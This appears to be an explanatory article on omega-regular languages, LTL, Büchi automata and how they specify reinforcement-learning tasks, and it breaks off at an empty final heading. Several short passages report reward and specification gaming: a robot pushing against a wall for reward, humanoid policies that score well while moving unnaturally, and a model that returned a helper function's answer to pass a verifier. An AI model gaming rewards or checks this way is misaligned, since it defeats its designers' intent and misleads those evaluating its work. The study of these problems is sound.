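# The limits of omega-regular languages as specifications for agents, and extensions such as signal temporal logic

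## Specifying an agent's behaviour with infinite traces

An omega-regular language is a set of infinite sequences that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can recognise. Software engineers have used such languages for decades to state what a program must do over an endless run, such as answer every request or never let two processes write to the same file at once. More recently, researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise numerical reward, have used them to specify tasks. A person writes the task as a logical formula, and an algorithm derives the reward from it. But some tasks are not omega-regular, others are omega-regular but require a lot of memory, and translating a formula into a reward can also go wrong. Signal temporal logic, which adds numerical thresholds and deadlines, addresses some of these problems.

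### A robot on patrol

A robot moves around a floor of nine square cells. Region A is the top left cell and region B is the top right. The hazard is a pit between them, and a robot that falls in can never get out.

| A | hazard | B |
|---|---|---|
| plain | slippery | plain |
| plain | plain | plain |

The robot must visit A and B infinitely often and never enter the pit. At each step it tries to move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into the outer wall. Every move works as intended, except that when the robot tries to move left or right from the centre cell, it has a 1% chance of sliding up into the pit instead.

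The standard model of such a setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez et al., 2026) defines an MDP with a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. It adds a set of atomic propositions, which are basic facts that are true or false at a given step, and a labelling function that maps each state to the facts true there. The patrol has nine states, one per cell, and starts in A. Its atomic propositions are "in A", "in B" and "in the hazard", so most cells have the empty label, ∅.

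A policy, which some papers call a strategy, is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, based on everything that has happened so far. Following a policy for ever produces an infinite sequence of states and actions, called a run. The run's sequence of labels is its trace. A robot that goes from A to B and back along the bottom row, well away from the slippery cell, produces the trace {A}, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, {B}, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, {A} and so on.

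Even this small job calls for memory. In the cell below A, a robot on its way out must go on and a robot on its way home must go up, so no single fixed action for that cell will do. (A robot that tossed a coin there, and wandered at random along the safe cells, would also keep reaching both regions with probability 1. It would merely take longer.)

### The objective as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses the patrol in one line:

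(GF A) ∧ (GF B) ∧ (G ¬hazard)

G stands for "globally", or always, and F for "finally", or eventually. The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The first bracket means that at every step, the robot is in A now or will be later, so it must visit A infinitely many times. A robot that visited A a million times and then stopped would violate the formula, because "eventually A" would be false after the last visit. The second bracket requires the same for B, and the third requires that the robot is never in the hazard. FG A, with the letters reversed, means that from some step onwards the robot is always in A, which would rule out any further visit to B.

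Underneath, LTL has only a few building blocks. Its formulas start from atomic propositions and combine them with "not", "or", X ("next") and U ("until"). Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the meaning step by step. Write w for a trace and wʲ for what is left of it after dropping the first j labels. Then:

- w satisfies a proposition p if p belongs to the first label of w;
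- w satisfies X φ if w¹ satisfies φ;
- w satisfies ψ U φ if, for some i ≥ 0, the tail wⁱ satisfies φ and every earlier tail satisfies ψ.

"Not" and "or" have their usual meanings. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ holds at every step.

Formulas over infinite traces can also describe tasks that end. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) gives the example F(A ∧ XF(B ∧ XF C)) ∧ G ¬D, which requires an agent to reach A, later B, and later C, without ever entering D. One pass through A, B and C is enough, whereas a patrol needs the combination GF to require infinitely many visits.

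### Büchi automata and the omega-regular class

Formulas are convenient for people, but algorithms can more easily use a machine that reads the trace one label at a time and tracks progress, usually a Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton has an alphabet (here, the possible labels), a finite set of states with one initial state, a transition function, and a set of accepting transitions. It accepts an infinite trace if some run on that trace takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

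For the patrol three states suffice. Call them "need A", which is the initial state, "need B" and "failed". Reading A in the state "need A" leads to "need B", and reading B in the state "need B" leads back to "need A". Only the second of these transitions is accepting. A label that contains the hazard leads from anywhere to "failed", which has no way out and no accepting transition. Any other label leaves the state unchanged. On the trace of the robot that keeps to the bottom row, the automaton moves like this:

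| Step | Label | Automaton | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {A} | need A → need B | no |
| 1–5 | ∅ | stays in need B | no |
| 6 | {B} | need B → need A | yes |
| 7–11 | ∅ | stays in need A | no |
| 12 | {A} | need A → need B | no |

The run takes the accepting transition every twelve steps, so the automaton accepts the trace. If the robot had stayed in A after step 12, the run would have taken the accepting transition only once and then remained in "need B" forever, so the automaton would have rejected the trace.

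This automaton is deterministic, so each label allows it only one move. Some objectives, such as FG A, require a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which guesses the moment from which the robot will stay in A and accepts if some guess is correct. Guesses about the future are hard to use for an agent that must act now, so learning methods use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which make no more guesses once they enter the part containing their accepting transitions.

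An omega-regular language is the set of infinite traces that some Büchi automaton accepts. Every LTL formula describes such a language, but some omega-regular languages cannot be described by any LTL formula. Wolper (1983) proved this in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* with the property that p holds at every even step and may or may not hold at odd steps. For example, a robot might have to keep its radio on at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, but be free to do as it likes in between. An automaton for this property needs little more than two alternating states, one where p must hold and one where anything is allowed.

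No LTL formula expresses the property that p holds at every even step, counting from zero. The obvious attempt, p ∧ G(p → X¬p) ∧ G(¬p → Xp), makes p strictly alternate, so it wrongly excludes the trace on which p is always true. Wolper considered traces on which p holds for i steps, fails once, and then holds for ever. He showed by induction on the structure of formulas that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such traces with i greater than n. But the property holds on these traces when i is odd and fails when i is even, so every formula gives the wrong answer on some of them.

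What LTL lacks, then, is the ability to count in cycles. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* makes this exact.

This 2026 paper states that the languages LTL can express are exactly the counter-free omega-regular languages. In a counter-free language, once a block of labels has occurred often enough in a row, adding further copies cannot change whether the trace belongs to the language. The same holds for blocks inside a part that repeats for ever. "Every even step" is not counter-free, because one extra p can change whether the trace belongs. Liu (2016), in *A Short Note on Infinite Union/Intersection of Omega Regular Languages*, lists four extensions of LTL that express exactly the omega-regular languages.

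### How good is a policy?

Each trace either satisfies the objective or does not. In a stochastic environment, a policy can produce many different traces, so its quality is measured by its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run under the policy has a trace in the language. The optimal satisfaction probability is the supremum over all policies.

In the patrol task, a small risk on each crossing can reduce the satisfaction probability to 0. The robot can get from A to B in four moves through the slippery centre or in six along the bottom row. The short way succeeds 99 times in 100, so the chance of surviving n crossings is 0.99ⁿ. This is about 37% for a hundred crossings and tends to zero as the patrol continues forever. The short way therefore has satisfaction probability 0, while the long way has 1. The result is the same for any nonzero chance of slipping on each crossing.

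Reinforcement learning ordinarily evaluates a policy by its discounted reward instead. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the discounted reward is the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the region it did not visit last. With γ = 0.9 the short way is worth 2.06 and the long way 1.26, so a learner that found the optimal policy would choose the route that ends in the pit. The short way is still worth more at γ = 0.99, by 19.6 to 16.3, but at γ = 0.999 the long way is worth 166 and the short way 71. How close γ must be to 1 for the long way to be worth more depends on the slip probability, which the designer may not know. Kazemi and colleagues add that learning becomes slower and less stable as γ approaches 1.

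The average reward drops the discount and takes the long-run reward per step, formally the lower limit of the expected total over N steps divided by N. The long way earns 1/6 per step. The short way earns 0 because the robot eventually ends up in the pit, and this ranking holds for any slip probability above zero. Kazemi and colleagues therefore favour the average for tasks without an end. However, the usual convergence guarantees assume that from every state some policy leads to every other, and a pit with no exit violates that. The average also does not measure the probability of satisfying the objective. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps with one that takes an accepting transition at every step but, with probability 0.5, never accepts at all. The first is more likely to satisfy the objective, but with a reward of 1 per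 accepting transition it averages only 0.1, while the second averages 0.5.

### Learning without a map

If the transition probabilities are known, standard algorithms can compute the maximum probability of satisfying the specification. A learning agent does not know these probabilities. It can use a model-based method, which estimates them from experience and plans with the estimates, or a model-free method, which improves its choice of actions without building a model. Model-free methods need less memory and have scaled well to large problems, and most work on omega-regular objectives aims to construct a suitable reward for them.

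Q-learning is the classic model-free method. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, an estimate of the discounted reward for taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes action a, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching B, all entries start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The first time the robot steps up into B, the entry for that move rises to 0.5. On the next trip, the move before it earns nothing but leads to a cell whose best entry is now 0.5, so its own entry rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The reward's effect spreads backwards in this way, one cell at a time. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges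 to the optimal values with probability 1, provided that rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The proof covers only tables. To keep trying every action, agents commonly take the one with the highest entry most of the time and a random one otherwise.

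### Why write the task in logic

A designer could skip the formula and write the reward by hand. For the patrol, they might give a reward of 1 for every step that ends in A or B. The best policy is then to stand in A and push against the wall for ever. Rewarding only visits that alternate between A and B fixes this, but such a reward depends on where the robot has been, so it can't be written as a function of only the current state and action. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a trip to a target and back. The designer has to add memory, for instance with a reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs rewards as it reads the trace.

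At γ = 0.9, if the robot slips one time in a hundred, the penalty for falling into the pit has to exceed about 35 times the reward for a visit before the long way becomes the better choice. If it slips one time in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed about 360 times the reward. The formula stays the same in both cases. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute this kind of trouble to the fact that a hand-written reward has to both define the task and guide the agent towards it. Shao's thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles as a case where rewards are hard to read and easily miss the true objective.

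Experts have this problem too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experienced practitioners design rewards and found that they tuned them to one learning algorithm. The practitioners also tended to judge each state and action in isolation, although the algorithm maximises the total reward. Language models now write and revise many reward functions, and unwanted behaviour can score as well on the tests of their work as on the rewards themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that 9 of 67 policies learned for a simulated humanoid's walking and crawling tasks earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward. The two raters, who were both authors on the paper, found all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well.

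Specifying a task in logic avoids guesswork about reward magnitudes, but an agent can exploit a weak formula just as it exploits a weak reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded whenever a verifier confirmed that its program met a formal specification. In one task the specification contained a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model could collect full reward by returning the helper's result. The patrol formula is also weak, because GF puts no limit on the time between visits. A robot can satisfy it while waiting a day before its second lap, a week before its third and a year before its fourth.

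## Objectives that no omega-regular language can express

The patrol formula lets the robot wait longer and longer between laps. A designer can require a visit to A at least once every twenty steps, because a larger automaton can count to twenty. But no Büchi automaton of any size accepts exactly the traces in which the waits stay below some finite limit that is not fixed in advance.

There are four main reasons why no omega-regular language can express a given objective. The objective may require unlimited counting. It may depend on a quantity such as a frequency or a cost. It may concern events at exact moments in continuous time. Finally, a single trace may not be enough to determine whether the objective is met, because that depends on several runs at once or on what the agent could have done.

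### Counting without a limit

A delivery robot receives orders and delivers parcels. At each step its label is {order}, {delivery} or ∅. The deliveries so far must never exceed the orders so far. Two orders followed by two deliveries satisfy this rule, but a third delivery before another order would break it.

Suppose a Büchi automaton with k states recognised this objective. For each i from 1 to k + 1, the trace with i orders, then i deliveries, then ∅ for ever obeys the rule, so the automaton has an accepting run on it. There are k + 1 of these runs and only k states, so two of the runs, one with m orders and one with n > m orders, are in the same state just after their last order. Following the first run up to that state and the second run from there gives another accepting run, because acceptance depends only on what happens infinitely often. But its trace has m orders and n deliveries,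 so the automaton accepts a trace that breaks the rule.

The proof works because the robot may make n deliveries after n orders but not after fewer. Each number of open orders therefore needs its own state, and that number has no limit, so no finite number of states is enough. If the shop stops taking orders when ten are open, twelve states are enough: one for each count from 0 to 10 and one for failure.

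If a designer adds the proposition "more deliveries than orders" and requires that it never hold, the counter moves from the automaton into the environment, and an MDP with finitely many states cannot store it either.

Bounded waiting is also impossible to express with an omega-regular language, for a related reason. This objective requires infinitely many visits to A and some limit on the waits between them, where the limit may differ from trace to trace. The proof uses two facts. First, if two languages are omega-regular, so is the set of traces that belong to one but not the other. Second, every nonempty omega-regular language contains a trace that eventually repeats a finite sequence forever, because an accepting run takes some accepting transition twice, and repeating the part of the run between those two occurrences forever gives another accepting run.

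If bounded waiting were omega-regular, the set of traces that satisfy GF A but not bounded waiting would be omega-regular too. These traces visit A infinitely often, with waits that exceed every limit. Waits of 1, 2, 3 and so on give one such trace, so the set is not empty and would have to contain a trace that ends in a loop. But a looping trace that visits A infinitely often must visit it on every pass through the loop, which keeps its waits bounded. Bounded waiting is therefore not omega-regular, and a designer writing an omega-regular specification has to choose a specific limit.

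### Frequencies and costs

Suppose the robot should spend at least half its time in the lobby. Let p be true when it is there, and write q for a step at which p is false. The objective is that the fraction of the first T steps at which p is true has a lower limit of at least 1/2 as T grows.

Assume that an automaton with N states recognises this objective. The trace (p^N q^N)^ω, which alternates N steps of p with N steps of q forever, has a long-run share of p of exactly 1/2, so the automaton has an accepting run on it. During each block of N q's, the run passes through N + 1 states, counting the one it starts from, so at least one state occurs twice. The run between the two occurrences is a loop that reads only q's.

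Consider a new run that goes round that loop one extra time in every block. In each block it takes the same set of transitions as the old run, so the same transitions occur infinitely often and the new run is also accepting. But each block of N p's now comes with at least N + 1 q's, so the long-run share of p is at most N/(2N + 1), which is less than 1/2.

With three states and a loop of length one, the share drops from 1/2 to 3/7, or about 43%. Going round the loop one extra time in the first block, two extra times in the second, three in the third and so on brings the share down to zero, and the automaton still accepts.

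Because acceptance depends only on which transitions recur for ever, how often the goal recurs, and at what price, drops out. The robot that patrols along the bottom row has satisfaction probability 1, but so does one that wanders round the safe cells fifty times between visits and drains its battery. A limit on average energy use would separate them, but it fails by the same loop argument as the lobby objective. (A limit on a single reading, such as a battery level above 20%, is easier, because the designer can make it an atomic proposition.)

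### Deadlines in continuous time

An omega-regular language represents time only as the step number. This suits an MDP, which moves in steps. But physical events can happen at any moment, so a record of them must pair each label with a real number for its time.

A robot might be required to reply to every alarm within five seconds. In two runs the alarm rings at time 0, but the reply comes at 4.9 seconds in one and 5.1 seconds in the other. Both runs have the same labels in the same order, so an automaton that reads only labels must accept both or reject both, and it misclassifies one of them. Adding the times to the labels does not help, because the alphabet has to be finite.

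Sampling once a second turns the deadline into a count of steps, which an automaton can check, but it also rounds the times. Suppose the system records each event at the next whole second. If an alarm sounds at 0.1 seconds and the reply comes at 5.9, the reply takes 5.8 seconds, which is too late. If the alarm sounds at 0.9 and the reply comes at 5.1, the reply takes 4.2 seconds, which meets the deadline. The system records both cases as an alarm at second 1 and a reply at second 6. Sampling a thousand times a second limits the doubtful cases to replies within about a thousandth of a second of the deadline, but the automaton then has to count a thousand times as many steps.

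Timed automata remove the rounding by adding real-valued clocks, all running at the same speed, to finite automata. A transition can reset a clock to zero and can have a condition such as "clock x shows at most 5". If one reply answers all the alarms before it, a single clock is enough. The automaton resets the clock when an alarm rings and no other alarm is waiting, and checks it when the reply comes. Metric temporal logic can express the same deadline as the formula G(alarm → F[0,5] reply), where F[0,5] means "at some moment within the next five seconds".

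If the robot must reply exactly five seconds after each alarm, and any number of alarms can ring within five seconds, no fixed number of clocks can time them all. Metric temporal logic can still express this requirement, using F[5,5] in place of F[0,5].

Signal temporal logic also attaches time intervals to its operators. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, leave it out of their comparison because they regard it as equivalent to LTL when both environment and time are discrete. That is reasonable if the question is which traces satisfy a formula. But signal temporal logic also measures the degree to which a trace satisfies a formula, and LTL has no counterpart to this measure.

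### Properties that one trace cannot settle

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its start state, even if it never does.

A robot is instructed to remain able to leave any room it enters. It walks into a room and stays there forever. In one building the door remains open, and in another it locks behind the robot. The two runs have the same trace, but the robot has followed the instruction only in the first building. A language either contains that trace or does not, so no language, omega-regular or not, gives the right answer in both buildings.

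Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal because they depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. They point out that LTL formulas concern only what actually happens, whereas computation tree logic (CTL) can express many modal statements because its formulas refer to all the possible futures branching from a state. The CTL formula AG EF start means that from every reachable state, some path leads back to the start.

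Ordinary reward functions have the same weakness. Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as one that may depend on the environment's transition function as well as on the state and action. They prove that in any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way as the modal reward. But if the dependence on the transition function makes a real difference, no single ordinary reward does so in every environment.

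Omega-regular languages allow the same workaround. A designer who knows the map can mark every state from which a return is possible and require the agent to stay in those states. On the patrol floor, those are all the cells except the pit, so G ¬hazard is enough. In a building with a one-way door, the same formula would let the robot lock itself out. Skalse and Abate object that listing the safe states by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to specify tasks for environments that nobody has mapped. They also suggest that modal tasks could help when a simulator understates some risks, because an agent that learned there to avoid states *near* danger may cope better in the real world than one that learned to avoid only the danger.

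Secrecy also depends on more than one trace, but in a different way. Suppose a courier robot carries either medicine or letters, and an onlooker who sees only its route should not be able to tell which. A robot that always turns left meets this requirement, and so does one that always turns right. Between them they produce all four combinations of parcel and direction, so any language that expressed the requirement would have to contain all four traces. But then it would also allow a robot that turns left with medicine and right with letters, which reveals the parcel every time. Computer scientists call requirements on whole sets of traces hyperproperties. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, expresses some of them with phrases such as "for every pair of traces".

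Fairness and risk depend on the probabilities of traces. Suppose the robot has one dose of a medicine and two patients who need it equally, and gives it to the first patient with probability x. A designer may want to maximize the smaller of the two patients' chances, which requires x = 1/2. The probability of satisfying any language is x·v₁ + (1 − x)·v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are 1 or 0 according to whether the language contains the corresponding trace. This is linear in x, so it cannot peak at x = 1/2. A reward function allows other values for v₁ and v₂, but the expected reward is still linear in x.

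Skalse and Abate prove a general result of this kind for rewards. Suppose a designer ranks policies by combining their expected returns on several reward functions. A single Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current transition, can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does. Except in degenerate cases, such a reward therefore cannot rank policies by their worst return, by one return with another used only to break ties, or by how many returns reach a set threshold.

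Their result on risk is similar. Many people would prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this caution by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that for a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward has a return that equals such a function of another Markovian reward's return on all trajectories. The function can only rescale the return and add a constant. They note that exceptions can exist if only the trajectories possible in a particular environment count, but finding one requires detailed knowledge of that environment.

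A limit on risk can also be a threshold, where the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.5 and any higher probability is equally good. Subramani and colleagues prove that no method that gives each trajectory a value and takes the average can express this. The average is again a straight line in the probability of success, and a line that is flat between 0.5 and 1 is flat everywhere. Satisfaction probability is such an average, so the result covers every omega-regular language. A designer can still put the threshold outside the language, by asking for any policy whose satisfaction probability is at least 0.5.

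Whether anyone should want such a preference is debatable. Subramani and colleagues explain that, with finitely many possible trajectories, any preference that no average can express violates the continuity or the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory. The threshold violates independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option leave their order unchanged. Under the threshold, a 100% and a 50% chance of success are equally good. If a coin toss first decides whether the robot may try, the chances become 50% and 25%, and the first is better. Subramani and colleagues themselves wonder how much a designer gains from formalisms that go beyond averages.

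### Where LTL and rewards differ

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including LTL, discounted Markovian rewards, reward machines and average rewards. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They consider only stationary policies, which choose each action, possibly at random, based on the current state alone.

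Comparing formalisms by the policy rankings they can express matters because training often stops short of the optimum, and the objective then has to rank imperfect policies correctly too. Markovian rewards would easily pass a test that required only that a formalism can make a desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate show that for any deterministic stationary policy, some Markovian reward makes it optimal.

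A few tiny environments are enough to separate the four formalisms. In one, the agent can either stay in its starting state or leave it permanently. Consider policies that leave with probability α at each step. If α = 0, the LTL formula "never leave" has satisfaction probability 1. For any α > 0, that probability is 0, because the agent will almost surely leave eventually. Average reward can separate α = 0 from α > 0 in the same way.

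No discounted reward can make every policy that might leave the starting state equally bad and the policy of always staying strictly better, because a tiny change in the policy makes only a tiny change in the discounted return. With a reward of 1 for each step in the starting state and γ = 0.9, staying for ever is worth 10, leaving with probability 0.001 per step is worth 9.91, and leaving with probability 0.01 is worth 9.17. Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines have the same limit, since the machine's memory does not remove the discounting. This insensitivity to small changes also lets a discounted reward favour the short way past the pit in the patrol example.

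Unlike omega-regular languages, rewards can express objectives with more than two grades. Suppose the environment has one state and three actions, and the designer wants always choosing the first action to rank above always choosing the second, and that above always choosing the third. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 produce this ranking. No LTL formula can, because each of these policies produces a single trace, and a formula is either true or false on it. The same argument applies to every omega-regular language. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an office robot that should deliver both mail and coffee, preferably fetching the mail first so that the coffee stays hot. A formula can require mail first or allow either order, but it cannot rank mail first above coffee first and coffee first above no delivery.

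The average reward has limits too. It is the same for any two routes to a final state where the agent stays forever, because the rewards from a finite number of steps do not affect it. LTL can require the agent to pass through a state on the preferred route, and a discounted reward can give the agent a higher return for doing so.

A reward that depends on past actions can express some preferences that a Markovian reward cannot. Suppose an environment alternates between two states, the agent starts in either with equal probability, and it can take action a or b in each. The designer prefers policies that take different actions in the two states. To rank "a in the first state, b in the second" above "a in both", a Markovian reward must give b a higher reward than a in the second state. To rank "b in the first state, a in the second" above "b in both", it must do the opposite. The same contradiction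 arises when the objective is the average of a Markovian reward. A reward machine can express the preference by recording the last action and giving reward when the next one differs. Among the four deterministic policies, the LTL formula F a ∧ F b is true for exactly the preferred ones.

| Task | Discounted reward | Reward machine | Average reward | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave; every chance of leaving is equally bad | no | no | yes | yes |
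| Rank three actions strictly | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Prefer one route to a shared final state | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Take different actions in two alternating states | no | yes | no | yes |

So neither LTL nor discounted rewards can replace the other, and some objectives need both. Hahn and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game that rewards the agent for hitting targets, on the assumption that the agent will also try to finish the race. A better objective would require the agent to finish and, subject to that, maximise the reward for targets. They note that neither a reward machine nor a logical formula can express this directly, and they propose combining the two.

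A formalism that gives each trajectory an arbitrary real value can express everything these four can. Subramani and colleagues prove that a Markovian reward is just as expressive if the designer may apply any function to its discounted return before taking the average. Their construction gives every transition a different reward and uses a discount factor so small that no two trajectories have the same return, much as the digits of a decimal identify a number. The function can then recover the trajectory from its return and assign it any value. This needs numbers of unlimited precision, as they acknowledge, so it offers little help to someone building a robot.

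The restriction to stationary policies also leaves out the patrol, where the robot must remember which region comes next. The impossibility results still hold when policies may use memory, because a formalism that cannot rank the stationary policies correctly cannot correctly rank a larger set that includes them. Some of the positive results do not carry over. Subramani and colleagues did not study how hard each formalism is to optimise, though they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. Yang (2025) addresses this side of the subject in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, asking what an agent can learn from LTL objectives, from objectives that an algorithm can compute, and from objectives that no algorithm can compute.

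## Objectives that omega-regular languages express only at great cost

A finite automaton can count to any fixed number, so a deadline measured in whole steps is omega-regular. But each value of the count needs its own state, so the automaton grows with the numbers in the specification. Large automata slow learning because the agent usually learns on the product, in which the MDP and the automaton run in step. A Q-learning table for the product has an entry for every combination of MDP state, automaton state and action.

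### Counting steps with states

Suppose the robot must reach a region p within k steps, so that p is true at some step from 0 to k. The automaton starts in a waiting state and moves to the next one each time it reads a label without p. It needs k + 1 waiting states, one for each step from 0 to k, plus one state for success and one for failure. No two waiting states can be merged, because they leave different numbers of steps until the deadline. For k = 20, the automaton has 23 states, and its product with the nine-cell patrol floor has up to 207.

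LTL has no numeric time bounds, so in discrete time it expresses a deadline by nesting the next operator X. The requirement that p hold within three steps becomes p ∨ X(p ∨ X(p ∨ Xp)), and a deadline of a thousand steps takes a thousand X's. The formula becomes unreadable as the deadline grows. Vasile, Aksaray and Belta (2016), in *Time Window Temporal Logic*, write that LTL cannot describe tasks with explicit time constraints, such as servicing B within five time units of every visit to A. In discrete time, LTL can describe these tasks with the same nesting.

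Recurring deadlines require more states. Suppose that from every step onwards the patrol robot must visit A within k steps and also B within k steps. The direct construction counts the steps since the last visit to each region. Each count runs from 0 to k, which gives (k + 1)² pairs, plus a state for failure. A cleverer construction can remove only one state. The pair in which both counts have reached k can be merged with the failure state, because the robot can't be in two places at the next step. Any two of the other pairs leave different deadlines, so some continuation succeeds after one and fails after the other. Each further region multiplies the number of combinations by k + 1.

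| Requirement | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach p within k steps | 8 | 23 | 103 |
| Keep visiting two regions, each within k steps | 37 | 442 | 10,202 |
| Keep visiting five regions, each within k steps | 7,777 | 4,084,102 | about 10.5 billion |

The original patrol formula, which sets no deadlines, needed three states.

Shortening the time step enlarges the automaton just as lengthening the deadline does. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of visiting A and B every three minutes during a ten-minute mission. An automaton for this task must count the steps since the last visit to each. The two counts have 16 possible combinations with one-minute steps and 32,761 with one-second steps, and the automaton must also track when the mission ends. Aksaray and colleagues consider such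 automata difficult to construct and let the agent store its recent states instead.

Limits on how often something may happen require a different kind of memory. Suppose the robot may use a machine at most three times in any ten consecutive steps. The automaton has to track when each use will drop out of the ten-step window, so a single count of recent uses is not enough. The direct construction therefore stores whether the robot used the machine in each of the last nine steps. Of the 512 possible records, 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130 contain at most three uses and are admissible.

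Some of these records can be merged. If the only use was nine steps ago, it shares just one more window with the future, and that window can contain at most two uses, so the record is equivalent to one with no uses. Merging all such records leaves 120, the number of ways to choose 3 things from 10. For at most ten uses in any hundred steps, the same argument gives the number of ways to choose 10 things from 100, or about 17 trillion.

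Clocks make such specifications shorter to write. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds them to reward machines, so that a deadline becomes a condition such as y ≤ 14 on a transition. But the agent must still distinguish the clock readings when it learns, which brings back the extra states. If M is the largest number in any condition, a clock that ticks in whole units has M + 2 relevant readings: 0 to M, and "more than M". The paper's example of a taxi that must pick up a passenger in time has two clocks and an M of 14, so every pair of taxi state and machine state splits into 16² = 256 states. Measuring time in tenths of a unit would raise this to about 20,000.

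Much of this enlarged table is repetitive because the clock readings don't affect how the taxi moves. Roy and colleagues therefore use each observed move to also update the entries for several nearby clock readings, which consistently raised their agents' returns.

Vasile and colleagues instead change the logic. Their time window temporal logic has operators for holding a condition, finishing within a window and doing tasks in sequence. It can state in one short line that the robot must service A for three time units within the window [0, 5] and then B for two within [4, 9]. Their version of the same task in metric temporal logic lists three possible starting times for A and, for each, four for B. They build one automaton that covers every version of the task with earlier or later deadlines, and the complexity of building it does not depend on the length of the windows. However, the logic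 covers only tasks of bounded duration, so it cannot express an endless patrol.

### From formula to automaton

A short formula can need a huge automaton even without long deadlines. For example, a guard robot might see a series of badges, each with an n-bit code, and then a visitor's badge, which must match one of the earlier ones. An LTL formula can state this by comparing codes bit by bit, and its length grows roughly with n². A deterministic automaton has to store the set of codes seen so far. There are 2ⁿ codes, so there are 2^(2^n) possible sets. Three-bit codes give 256 sets, and five-bit codes give about 4.3 billion.

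A nondeterministic automaton can guess which of the early badges will match and store only that code, so it needs about n·2ⁿ states. A limit-deterministic automaton can do the same for a single visitor. But if a new series of badges and a new visitor arrive every day forever, the limit-deterministic automaton must eventually stop guessing, and after that it has to store sets of codes too.

*One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) shows how to translate any LTL formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with an exponential increase in size, or into a limit-deterministic one with a double exponential increase. Both bounds are optimal in the worst case.

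The double exponential arises because an automaton has to track what the rest of the trace must satisfy. In the simplest constructions, each state is a formula that describes this requirement. For G(alarm → F reply), the initial state is the formula itself. After an unanswered alarm, the state becomes F reply ∧ G(alarm → F reply), and a reply changes it back. In general, every state combines parts of the original formula with "and" and "or". A set of n parts can be true or false in 2ⁿ ways, so at most 2^(2^n) combinations differ in meaning.

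Some nondeterministic automata, called good-for-MDPs automata, are safe to use for learning because an agent can make the automaton's guesses itself, as extra actions, without lowering the best achievable probability of satisfying the objective in any MDP. *On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe and Tang, 2023) proves that they can be exponentially smaller than good-for-games automata, a stricter class that can itself be exponentially smaller than deterministic automata. But good-for-MDPs automata can also be exponentially larger than unrestricted nondeterministic automata, so a designer may still need a much larger automaton if the agent is to make the guesses.

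Most formulas that people write are far from the worst case. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) studies obligations, which are combinations of "something bad never happens" and "something good happens at least once". It counts 40 obligations among 55 widely used specification patterns, and at least 262 among 959 formulas from a competition for synthesis tools. Obligations have deterministic automata that can be minimized in polynomial time, and the paper reports much faster translation into automata with a compact representation that shares common parts between states.

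The smallest automaton can still be enormous, as it is for the single-visitor badge task and the deadlines in the table above, all of which are obligations. The patrol formula is not an obligation, because GF requires infinitely many visits, yet it needs only three states. The number of states therefore depends on how much of the past the automaton has to distinguish, and a designer often learns that number only by running the translation.

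### Measurements become true or false

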